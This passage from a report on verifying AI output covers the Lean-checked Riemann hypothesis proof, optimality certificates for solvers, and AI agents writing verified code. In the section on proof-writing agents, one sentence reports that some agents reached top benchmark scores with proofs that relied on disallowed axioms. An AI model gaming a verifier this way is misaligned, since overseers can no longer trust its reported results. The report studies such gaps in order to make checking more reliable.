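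**Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?** Besides bugs in the kernel, the danger is library code that interferes with the check. According to the Lean manual, the editor's ordinary sign of acceptance protects against unfinished proofs and honest bugs, but not against imported libraries written dishonestly. The communities therefore checked the export file. A checker reads this file as data and never runs the code that produced it, so malicious code in the original cannot act during the check.

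They also used several independently written checkers. The reports disagree about which of them have themselves been proved correct:

| Checker | Result on the Riemann proof | Is there a proof that it cannot accept a false proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted | Neither report mentions one |
| con-leche | Accepted | Yes, according to both reports |
| con-ron | Accepted | Yes, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities |
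| nanoda | Accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads, according to Xataka | Yes, according to ENTER.CO; the joint statement does not say so |

The joint statement is probably the better guide, because it comes from the people who organized the checks, whereas ENTER.CO was summarizing Sutherland's page for a general audience. The two sources also differ on a smaller point about the official kernel. According to the joint statement of 21 November, the kernel had checked the export. ENTER.CO reported that two further runs with the kernel were still in progress on 22 November, although it had already accepted every module separately. Both accounts can be true if different people started the runs.

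A proof that a checker is sound is useful even when several checkers agree, because they all implement the same logic and a flaw in it would affect them all. The proofs for con-leche and con-ron show that neither checker can accept a false proof, assuming that the usual axioms of set theory are sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable, but mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century, and an error there would threaten far more than the Riemann hypothesis. People who accept the result still have to trust the computers that ran the checks and the software that compiled the checkers.

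This leaves very little doubt. Sutherland put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". The communities announced on 21 November, a day after the release, that they had full confidence in the proof.

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Institute's rules for awarding the prize require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge.

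### Other AI results in 2026

Few other AI results of the year did as well on the four questions. The year's results differ mainly in how much of the work came with a Lean proof and who wrote the formal statements.

Another Clay prize concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard mathematical model of a moving fluid. The prize question is roughly whether a flow that starts out smooth stays smooth forever or can break down. In September 2026, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published papers showing that solutions of some fluid equations can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI announced the same day that its AI agents had found a solution to a version of Navier–Stokes with an outside force. The search reportedly cost 15 million dollars and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel.

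Whether a forced version settles the prize problem depends on the specification. The official problem description accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that smooth flows stay smooth when there is no outside force, and the other two say that a flow can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed. A forced breakdown could therefore satisfy the official wording if the force and the starting flow meet its conditions, but it would leave open what happens to a fluid without an outside force. Lean can check a proof of any of the four statements, but it can't determine which of them is mathematically interesting. On the day the Riemann proof came out, Hindustan Times still described the Poincaré conjecture as the only solved Clay problem.

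The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes a change in how mathematicians used Lean in these papers. They used a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a readable account of it. Buckmaster held back one result because Lean hadn't verified it. Posting a Lean proof is better than announcing a result with no certificate, as Lucas did with 2^67 − 1, since nobody without a proof can post a complete Lean file. But the file doesn't show who had the ideas in it, and the September papers led to a public dispute over credit.

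In October, OpenAI published several hundred manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) counts 722, while Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* counts 719. Many came with Lean proofs. For these, a mathematician has to read the statement and its definitions, but the kernel checks the argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and these still need referees. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof of the Kepler conjecture, so it's hard to see how human referees could keep up with a model that produces manuscripts by the hundred. The good record of the checked results is no reason for more confidence in the unchecked ones, since a gap in the argument may well be why the model failed to formalize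 a result.

The Stacks Project is an open reference work on algebraic geometry and related fields, which Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had translated the whole work, roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The theorems were already known, and the aim was to give people and AI systems a verified foundation to build on. Mehta reports that the company gave its agents only a loose structure and let them find their own tasks. The company wasn't sure at the outset that the result would be coherent.

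The Stacks library is about as long as the Riemann proof, but its trusted base is much larger. All 17 million lines of the Riemann proof support one statement, which experts had vetted in advance. The library has thousands of statements, and each depends on definitions that may depend on many others. If an agent mistranslates a definition, the kernel can still accept every theorem that uses it, but those theorems will be true statements about the wrong objects.

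Using the library provides some protection against wrong definitions, because they often make later theorems false or impossible to prove, and someone then has to find out why. Much of the confidence in Mathlib's definitions comes from such use. The protection is weaker when the same agents translate both the definition and the later theorem, since they can adjust the theorem to fit a wrong definition. Axiom's announcement is therefore good reason to believe that the library is logically sound, but algebraic geometers will have to read and use it to judge whether its definitions and theorems match those in the Stacks Project.

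### Judgements that have no certificate

Besides proving theorems, mathematicians decide which problems to work on, which definitions to adopt and which proofs to teach. These decisions are some of the most important outputs in mathematics. An AI system might give advice on all of them, but Lean can't check that advice.

Lean can't certify that a conjecture is worth pursuing. Its kernel would accept a proof that 193,707,721 + 1 = 193,707,722 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an AI system could produce millions of true statements that nobody wants. One reason mathematicians valued the Riemann hypothesis is that they had proved many other theorems on the assumption that it, or its generalized version, was true. Lean can confirm each of those conditional theorems, and a program could count them, but the count measures the hypothesis's importance only if the theorems are themselves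 important, which Lean can't certify either. Alpöge had to make such a judgement when he steered Claude towards an approach he thought was promising, and only the finished proof showed that he was right.

Lean also cannot certify that a definition is the right one. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime number. If they did, 6 could be written as a product of primes in endless ways: 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on. The theorem that every whole number greater than 1 has a unique prime factorization would then have to exclude factors of 1. Both definitions are consistent, and Lean would accept either, but mathematicians prefer the usual one because it makes the theorems simpler. An AI system can propose a new concept and prove theorems about it, but other people usually have to work with the concept before they can tell whether it is the natural one.

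Like Cole's factors, a proof can be correct without explaining why the result is true. After the Riemann proof came out, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Mathematicians know roughly how the argument goes. It measures the size of a family of functions in two ways, which gives an upper bound and a lower bound. The same enormous quantity appears in both, so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves a limit on how irregular the primes can be, tight enough to rule out zeros in the wrong place. But people don't understand why the two bounds hold. Terence Tao's first impression was that they draw on the full strength of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a large body of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields.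 Few mathematicians know all of that well.

The situation may improve quickly. On 25 November, five days after the original release, a team at Anthropic published a version of the formal proof with 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has written an outline of the short version and a longer guide to the original. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

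A machine can measure a proof's length, but not how well the proof explains its result. A proof may be short because it relies on a trick that no one can use again. A better test of explanation is whether people who have studied the proof can then solve problems they couldn't solve before. That is an empirical question about mathematicians, and the evidence takes years to gather.

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. The Fields Medalist James Maynard said he was "super excited" to see the problem solved but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a proof that is both correct and understood would complete a partial dictionary between different branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". The Lean certificate guarantees that the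 proof is correct, but not that anyone understands it. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics published a protest questioning whether such work counts as progress in mathematics at all. Other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession defending its territory.

If the purpose of mathematics is human understanding, the protesters have a point, since 17 million lines that nobody has read add little to that understanding. But their objection seems too strong when applied to the Riemann proof. Number theorists can now drop an assumption from a large body of theorems, many of which they understand very well, and they have their first correct argument to study.

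## Combinatorial optimization

Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best choice among a finite but usually enormous number of options, such as the shortest route through a set of cities or the smallest circuit that does a given job. An AI system may claim that its solution is allowed, that it has the stated value, and that no allowed solution is better. A checker can settle the first two claims by substituting the solution into the problem's constraints and the formula for its value. The third claim covers every allowed solution, so it needs a separate certificate.

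The third claim can take far more work than the other two. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* recounts how Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding short tours, received a table of travel times between 81,998 South Korean bars in December 2024. The next day he found a tour of 15,386,177 seconds. Proving that no shorter tour exists took about two more months. The whole computation used about 44 years of processor time, spread over many processors.

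### Multipliers as a certificate

Linear problems are the exception, because their proofs of optimality are always short. Suppose an AI system has to choose x and y, neither of them negative, to make 3x + 2y as large as possible under three constraints:

- x + y ≤ 4
- x + 3y ≤ 6
- x ≤ 3

The system answers x = 3, y = 1, with value 11. Substitution confirms that this point is allowed, since 3 + 1 = 4, 3 + 3 = 6 and 3 ≤ 3, and that its value is 9 + 2 = 11.

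Doubling the first constraint gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the third gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11. Every allowed point satisfies this inequality, so 11 is the best possible value. The certificate consists of the multipliers (2, 0, 1), one for each constraint. The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative and that the weighted constraints add up to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Other multipliers give weaker bounds. With (3, 0, 0) we get 3x + 3y ≤ 12, and because y isn't negative, 3x + 2y can't exceed 12 either. This bound is correct but doesn't rule out a point that reaches 11.5. The duality theorem of linear programming guarantees that whenever a linear problem has a best value, some set of multipliers gives a bound exactly equal to that value.

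### When the answer must be in whole numbers

Many practical problems allow only whole numbers; a ward can't schedule half a nurse, for example. If the third constraint is changed to 2x ≤ 5 and x and y must be whole numbers, the best point becomes (2, 1), with value 8. But the fractional point (2½, 1⅙) also satisfies all three constraints, and its value is 9⅚. Any bound proved by multipliers alone also holds for fractional points, so they can't prove a bound below 9⅚.

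The proof has to use the whole-number requirement. Since 2x ≤ 5, x is at most 2½, and because x is a whole number, it is at most 2. Adding two-thirds of the second constraint to seven-thirds of x ≤ 2 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 8⅔. The left side is a whole number, so it is at most 8.

Two rounding steps were enough here, but a large problem may need millions. Solvers also split problems into cases, such as x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3, and prove a bound for each, splitting again where necessary. The number of cases can grow exponentially. Researchers don't expect every whole-number problem to have a short certificate, because that would make NP equal to coNP.

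The amount of splitting is hard to predict from a problem's size. The Korean tour needed 2,121 subproblems, while a 2018 tour of 49,687 British pubs needed 557,271. A chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories has 85,900 points, more than the Korean tour. According to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*, researchers solved it in 2005–06 with the Concorde program, and the shortest tour has length 142,382,641. A complete certificate for such a tour would record every split, the multipliers for each final case, and a justification for every extra constraint the solver added.

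### How solvers log their proofs

Certificates are useful even when the solver is a conventional program. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) reports that proof logging exposed nine cases, across four problems, in which Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly reported a solution as optimal. An exact-arithmetic version of the academic solver SCIP gave four wrong results. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes SCIP as currently too complex to verify formally. It can instead write a log that a separate checker can read.

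The simplest logs are for satisfiability problems, which are like 3-SAT except that each condition, called a clause, may join any number of alternatives with "or". For example, tonight's shift might have four rules: Ana or Ben must work, Ben works only if Ana does, Ana works only if Ben does, and they may not both work. A proof that these rules conflict can consist of one new clause, "Ana works". The checker confirms this clause by supposing that Ana doesn't work. The first rule then requires Ben to work, and the second requires Ana to work, which contradicts the supposition. The checker then adds "Ana works" to the list. The third rule now requires Ben to work as well, which the fourth forbids.

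The DRAT format builds long proofs from steps like this. It also lets a solver delete clauses it no longer needs and add clauses that don't follow from the existing ones but can't make a solvable problem unsolvable. These added clauses can express symmetry arguments. For example, if a problem asks for a division of numbers into two interchangeable parts, the solver can fix which part one of the numbers goes into. LRAT is a more detailed format that lists the earlier clauses that justify each new clause, so the checker doesn't have to search for them.

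Even a simple counting argument, like the one about the ward's 42 places, can become enormous in a proof that only combines clauses. *PBLean* (2026) explains that the VeriPB format avoids this by working with inequalities. VeriPB is for pseudo-Boolean problems, whose constraints are linear inequalities over variables that can only be 0 or 1. The 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition requires certificates in this format in one of its optimization tracks.

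VIPR serves a similar purpose for general integer programs. A VIPR file contains the problem in exact arithmetic and a derivation of the bound, which uses roundings like the ones above and steps that combine the bounds from two cases. But SCIP's certificates begin only after presolving, the stage in which the solver simplifies the problem, so checking them would not catch a mistake made at that stage.

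Mathematical proofs rarely fail the fourth condition, that checking them is practical, but optimization proofs sometimes do. Writing the log usually adds little to solving time, with a median of 10.7 percent in the study that caught Gurobi's errors. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports a median of 19 percent for a related kind of problem, although a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long with logging. Checking the log takes longer than writing it. In the Gurobi study, the VeriPB checker took a median of nearly six times as long as the solver. For problems with several objectives, *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) reports averages of roughly ten to thirty times.

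Splitting a proof into parts can make it small enough to check. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) describes a problem whose single VIPR certificate would have exceeded a terabyte, too large for the checker. The researchers divided the problem into 38 parts and checked a certificate for each, which took 1,970 seconds of processor time in total. The certificates don't prove that the 38 parts cover the whole problem, so the code that divided it must also be trusted.

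### Proofs that fill a data centre

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked how many of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be split into two parts so that neither part contains a whole triple. The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, and a program can check an example in a second, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. To prove that 7,825 is too many, the researchers divided the problem into a million cases and ran a solver on 800 processor cores for about two days. The DRAT proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, so they published a 68-gigabyte compressed version from which anyone can rebuild it.

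Other proofs of this kind range from a few gigabytes to more than two petabytes:

| What the proof shows | Size of proof | Cost of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Ramsey number R(3, 8) is 28 | 5.8 GiB | 6 hours |
| The Ramsey number R(3, 9) is 36 | 289 GiB | 6 days |
| No projective plane of order ten exists | 110 TiB | 3.8 years |
| Sorting the numbers up to 7,825 without a Pythagorean triple in either part is impossible | Almost 200 TB | About 16,000 core-hours, after 13,000 to rebuild the proof |
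| The fifth Schur number is 160 | More than 2 PB | A little over 36 processor-years |

The core-hours come from *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026), and the last row comes from *Schur Number Five* (2017), where a formally verified program did the checking. The first three rows come from *Can We Trust the Machine?* (Bright, 2026), which also shows why a certificate is better than running a search twice. A projective plane of order ten would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines in which every two lines meet in exactly one point, among other conditions. In 1988, after years of computing, Clement Lam and his colleagues announced that no such plane exists. In 2011 someone else repeated the search with different software and got the same answer. Bright's team confirmed that answer with a satisfiability solver, but the solver also found a partial plane that the 2011 search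 had supposedly ruled out. Neither of the earlier searches produced a log in which a checker could have found the error.

Some proofs are so large that nobody keeps them. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* reports checking each LRAT proof, deleting it and publishing only a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. A reader who doubts the result has to run the solver again to regenerate the proof, which loses much of the benefit of a certificate.

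### AI constructions prove one side

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the models try to improve the best ones. It became known in 2025 for new mathematical constructions. Each construction is a witness claim, so it proves a bound in only one direction.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. A checker only has to confirm that the centre of each outer sphere is two radii from the centre of the middle one, and that no two outer centres are closer together than that. This proves that the kissing number in 11 dimensions is at least 593. It doesn't show that 594 is impossible, and *Mathematical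 exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) says the researchers had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to find strong upper bounds.

An arrangement of 594 spheres is possible, and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that AI agents sharing their work on a platform called EinsteinArena raised the record to 604. Checking the new arrangement means comparing 182,106 pairs of spheres. Yang and colleagues' own AI system set records in nineteen other dimensions in September 2026. Two months later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) reported better arrangements in all of those dimensions, including seven of the nineteen. Mathematicians know the exact kissing number in only six dimensions: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

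AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. A checker can expand the 48 products and confirm that they combine into the 16 correct entries. Researchers have since extended the method to every number system in which one can divide by 2. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the additions and other minor operations the method needs from 315 to 204. Their account of the field in October 2026 lists a method with fewer multiplications, 47, only for number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. Nobody appears to have shown that 48 is the minimum for complex numbers.

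Later systems have beaten AlphaEvolve on other problems too:

| Problem | Goal | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | Best later result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 604 |
| Multiplications for 4 × 4 complex matrices | Lower | 49 | 48 | None lower |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.635863 | 2.635987 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |

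The circle-packing comparison comes from *Organon* (2026), where AlphaEvolve still held the record on a different problem, about autocorrelation. The last row comes from *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026). Mathematicians have proved that the constant in that row is greater than 0.379005, so at most about half a percent of improvement remains. Most constructions have no such tight bound, and a record may reflect how hard people have searched more than what is possible. On the overlap problem, even a baseline that took the best of 25,600 attempts beat AlphaEvolve.

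AI systems can also help prove bounds. Jason Yang (2026), in *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6*, used OpenAI's model to prove that multiplying a 3 × 2 matrix by a 2 × 4 matrix takes at least 20 multiplications. A method that uses 20 was already known, so 20 is the minimum. For a 4 × 2 matrix times a 2 × 4 matrix, he proved that at least 25 are needed, while the best known method uses 26. In *Epi* (2026), an AI research agent called Épi supplied exact dual certificates, which are related to the multipliers (2, 0, 1), for some of the bounds, but most of its 120 records were constructions.

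Pandey (2026), in *The Refutation Gap*, complains that proofs that no smaller circuit exists have not become routine in circuit design. Over twenty-five years, the best known size of a much-studied circuit for one step of the AES encryption standard fell from 108 gates to 88. The 88-gate version, found with the help of OpenAI models, came without a certificate, and nobody has published a lower bound for this circuit; the trivial bound is 32. Pandey's own software had reported 121 smaller circuits as optimal, but he could not know that all of these results were correct until he went back and certified them. Ten needed only a counting argument. The other 111 have DRAT proofs with a median size of 1.1 megabytes, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving.

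### Optimal for the problem as written

A certificate of optimality applies only to the problem as written. *The Cardinality of Identifying Code Sets for Soccer Ball Graph* (2024) calls the correctness of a conjecture's encoding "impossible to formally guarantee", while Bright hopes that researchers will eventually verify encodings in Lean. These views can both be right, because Lean can prove that an encoding matches a formal statement of the problem, but a person still has to judge whether that statement describes the intended problem. The same limit applies when an AI agent rewrites an optimization problem to make it easier to solve. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates that relate the rewritten problem to the original, but they can't show that the original was what the user needed.

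For the Pythagorean triples problem this judgement is easy, because the statement takes one sentence. It is harder for practical problems, which depend on data and simplifications. The World TSP is a travelling salesman problem that covers the populated places on Earth. The University of Waterloo's *Solving TSPs* reports that in October 2025 Yuichi Nagata shortened the best known tour by 44 metres, to about 7.5 million kilometres. The distances are calculated as if the Earth were a perfect sphere. An error of one part in a thousand would add up to 7,500 kilometres, so on the real Earth the new tour might well be longer than the old one. A proof that no tour is shorter would also hold only for the distances on a perfect sphere.

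Goals are harder to specify than distances. Suppose a school asks an AI system for the timetable with the fewest gaps in its teachers' days. The system returns one with 40 gaps and a valid certificate that no timetable has fewer. The timetable also gives one class all its mathematics lessons on Friday afternoon, because no rule forbids this. An optimizer ignores anything the model leaves out, even when saving one gap makes the timetable much worse in other ways, so the certificate gives no reason to expect that pupils or teachers will like the result.

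The certificate is still useful to the school, because it shows that a longer search won't help and that the rules have to change. The school can add a rule about Friday afternoons and run the system again. If the new certified optimum has 43 gaps, the two certificates together prove that the rule adds exactly three gaps, but the school still has to decide whether the rule is worth it.

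## Software and hardware designs

Once someone has written down the rules for a program or chip design, the claim that it obeys them is a mathematical statement that a proof can certify. But a program needs many rules because it has to behave properly on every input, and the people who order it rarely have a full list of what "properly" means.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A program specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program has to handle, and a postcondition, which describes how the output must relate to the input. A program is correct if it gives an output that meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. The specification doesn't restrict what the program does on other inputs.

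Sorting a list of numbers shows how easily a postcondition can be too weak. Sorting needs no precondition, since every list can be sorted. A natural first postcondition is that the output is in increasing order. But Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program can satisfy this by ignoring its input and always returning an empty list. Nothing in an empty list is out of order, so the checker will accept a proof that this useless program is correct.

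The obvious repair is to require that the output also has the same elements as the input. Even this needs care. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3, then the output is in order and every number in one list appears in the other, but a 3 has gone missing. The postcondition has to count repeats. In Lean it could look like this:

```lean
theorem mySort_correct (input : List Nat) :
    (mySort input).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (mySort input).Perm input
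```

The first half requires each number in the output to be no larger than any later one, and the second requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Only one list meets both conditions for any given input, so an output that meets them must be correct.

Preconditions can also be wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. If the precondition requires each number to be strictly greater than the one before, the specification doesn't cover the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, and a program that mishandles that list still counts as correct. If the writer leaves out the precondition, the usual fast search method fails the specification, because it works only on sorted lists. The first mistake is more dangerous because the proof is still accepted, whereas the second is noticed when nobody can prove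 the program correct.

### From memory safety to helpfulness

Some software properties are much easier to specify than others. This table starts with the most precisely specified property and ends with one that has no specification.

| Property | Specification | Who has to write it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory safety | The program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use | The designers of the programming language, once for all programs |
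| Equivalence to a reference program | The two programs give the same output for every input | Nobody, if a reference program exists |
| Full functional correctness | A postcondition that rules out every wrong output | An expert, for each program |
| Secrecy of data | Changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe | An expert, who also has to decide what outsiders can observe |
| Usability or helpfulness | None | Nobody can |

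Memory safety is the easiest property to specify because the same rule applies to every program. Equivalence to a reference program is nearly as easy to specify, but an equivalent program will also reproduce the reference's bugs. Specifying full correctness requires someone to understand the task well enough to state what the program must do without describing one particular way of doing it.

Secrecy is harder to verify because it is a claim about pairs of runs. A proof has to show that an outsider can't tell apart two runs that differ only in the secret. A password checker fails this test, because anyone who makes a guess learns whether it was right. Its specification has to permit that leak while forbidding others. The specification also has to list what an outsider can observe, which may include how long the program takes to answer.

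A company might define a helpful program as one that users give at least four stars on average. That can be measured, but it can't be proved from the code because it is an empirical claim about users. The other four properties can be proved for a particular program despite Rice's theorem, which only rules out a method that works for all programs.

### What verified software has achieved

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls access to memory and devices, so a bug in it can undermine every other program on the machine. According to Donaldson, seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code, and the proofs that the code matches its specification are around 165,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof assistant, or about 19 lines of proof per line of code. When the kernel's developers published their proof in 2009, they estimated that the work had taken about 20 person-years,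 with roughly 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and libraries. They found 144 bugs in the C code that testing had missed.

Changes also take a lot of work. Donaldson reports that adding one feature, reply capabilities, to seL4 took around a person-year of re-verification. He also cites a study which suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, so doubling the length of a specification would make its proof about four times as long.

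CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into instructions a processor can run. Its main theorem is, roughly, that the translated program behaves as the source program does. The development has 42,000 lines written in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Donaldson breaks these down into about 6,000 lines for the compiler, 4,000 that define what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 of proof. The definitions of C and of the processor's instructions belong to the trusted base, because a wrong definition of C would make the theorem true of some other language. The rest of the 4,000 lines define the intermediate languages the compiler uses during translation. Nobody has to trust those, because the theorem is only about the C program and the finished instructions.

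*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr of the University of Utah, describes tests of CompCert and other compilers using Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid program. CompCert's bugs were in parts that its proof did not cover. By early 2011 its developers had fixed them, and six processor-years of further testing found no wrong code.

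The US defence research agency DARPA tested verified software against human attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The contractors rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird, with seL4 and other verified components. In one trial, a team of professional hackers started with control of the part of the helicopter's computer that ran its camera. After six weeks, they had not broken out of that part and reached the flight controls. The trial involved only one team, and much of the helicopter's software was unverified. But the attackers could target the proof's assumptions, which the proof itself can't test.

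For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reviewed and tested three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network: IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi. Despite the proofs, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

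So the proofs were sound, and the bugs were in the trusted base or in code outside the proof. These systems make formal verification look somewhat better than it is, since their developers chose problems small and stable enough to verify. Verification took 19 lines of proof per line of code, so hardly anyone had the resources to try it on larger or less stable problems.

### AI systems that write and prove code

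AI systems can do some of the work of writing programs and proving them correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for both a program and a proof. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for the language Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny and Verus hand many proof steps to an automatic solver, whereas Lean usually needs more explicit proofs. The tasks also differed between languages, so the percentages are not a direct comparison of the languages.

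The Lean score rose quickly, mainly because of changes in how models were run rather than better models. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports results on 423 of the Lean tasks, on which GPT-5 had originally scored 22.5 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 24.6 percent under nearly the same conditions. When it could also reason before answering, search Lean's library and build on its own failed attempts, it scored 60.3 percent. Some tasks stayed hard even then, such as arithmetic with very long binary numbers, on which it scored 19.4 percent.

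By October 2026 agents could solve nearly all of a 100-task subset of VeriSoftBench, a test in which they must supply the missing proofs for 500 statements from real Lean projects. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) found that agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of these tasks. Excluding proofs that relied on disallowed axioms lowered one agent's perfect score to 89. The paper did not cover the other 400 tasks, which may be harder.

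Writing and verifying a whole program is harder than completing a single proof. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write all the code for 43 multi-file projects and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 percent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ye and colleagues gave more weight to the completed projects, because the code may violate a specification that has no proof. The agents had 90 minutes for each project, and stronger models have come out since, so agents in late 2026 could probably complete more. The unproved specifications tended to depend on the same few missing facts about the whole project, which more work on individual proofs would not supply.

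Verified programs can also be too slow to use. *AxDafny* (2026) describes a system that wrote verified solutions to 75 of 100 easy competition problems and 52 of 100 medium ones. The researchers translated these solutions into Python and ran the competition's original tests:

| Difficulty | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
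| Medium | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the 127 programs gave a wrong answer in the test cases it finished. The translation into Python probably accounts for some of the slowness, but the specifications required only correct answers, so the system didn't need to find a fast method. A program that sorts by trying every arrangement also satisfies the Lean specification above, though it may have to try about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements to sort 20 numbers.

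In three of the projects, Ye and colleagues saw agents replace an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one that met the same specifications. The simpler code was easier to prove correct but less efficient. A customer who cares about speed has to include it in the specification or measure it separately.

Metz, a reporter for The New York Times, names &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence among the start-ups that hope to sell verification as a service. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor and co-founder of &Truth, told him that the formal methods behind the recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Metz adds that someone must first write a specification of how an application should behave. Existing commercial software usually doesn't have one.

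### How often the specification is wrong

AI systems can also write specifications, but no proof kernel catches the mistakes in them. Agarwal and colleagues turned 581 programming-competition problems into specification-writing tasks. They tested each specification by running it on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs, including cases that competitors had devised to break each other's programs. For 77.8 percent of the problems, the best model wrote a specification that passed every test. Other leading models did so for 51.1 to 57.8 percent. When the researchers used a language model instead of the tests to judge the specifications, it missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests had caught.

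Low scores on such tasks sometimes reflect the difficulty of proof rather than bad specifications. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models try to prove that each specification accepted known correct answers. The best model's specifications passed the whole evaluation only 28.05 percent of the time. But even with expert-written specifications for the same 164 problems, the best model could prove all the correct answers acceptable in only 30.49 percent of cases.

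For oversight, the more useful figure is how many errors remain after the usual checks. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *AUXSPEC*. Their system produced Lean files containing a specification and a program for each of several thousand programming problems, and kept only those that passed tests and satisfied AI judges. The researchers then checked 300 of these files by hand and also tried to prove the programs correct. They found errors in 22, or about 7 percent. People found 21 of these by comparing the files with the original problems, and the proof attempts exposed only one more. The problems were short puzzles with clear instructions. Ordinary business software has longer and vaguer requirements, so its error rate could well be higher.

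Amster and colleagues tested ways of catching unfaithful specifications. Their test cases included 182 Dafny examples with a known defect, all of which passed verification because the creators of the examples chose defects that would pass. The result shows that a verifier offers no protection against this kind of mistake, but it doesn't measure how common the mistake is.

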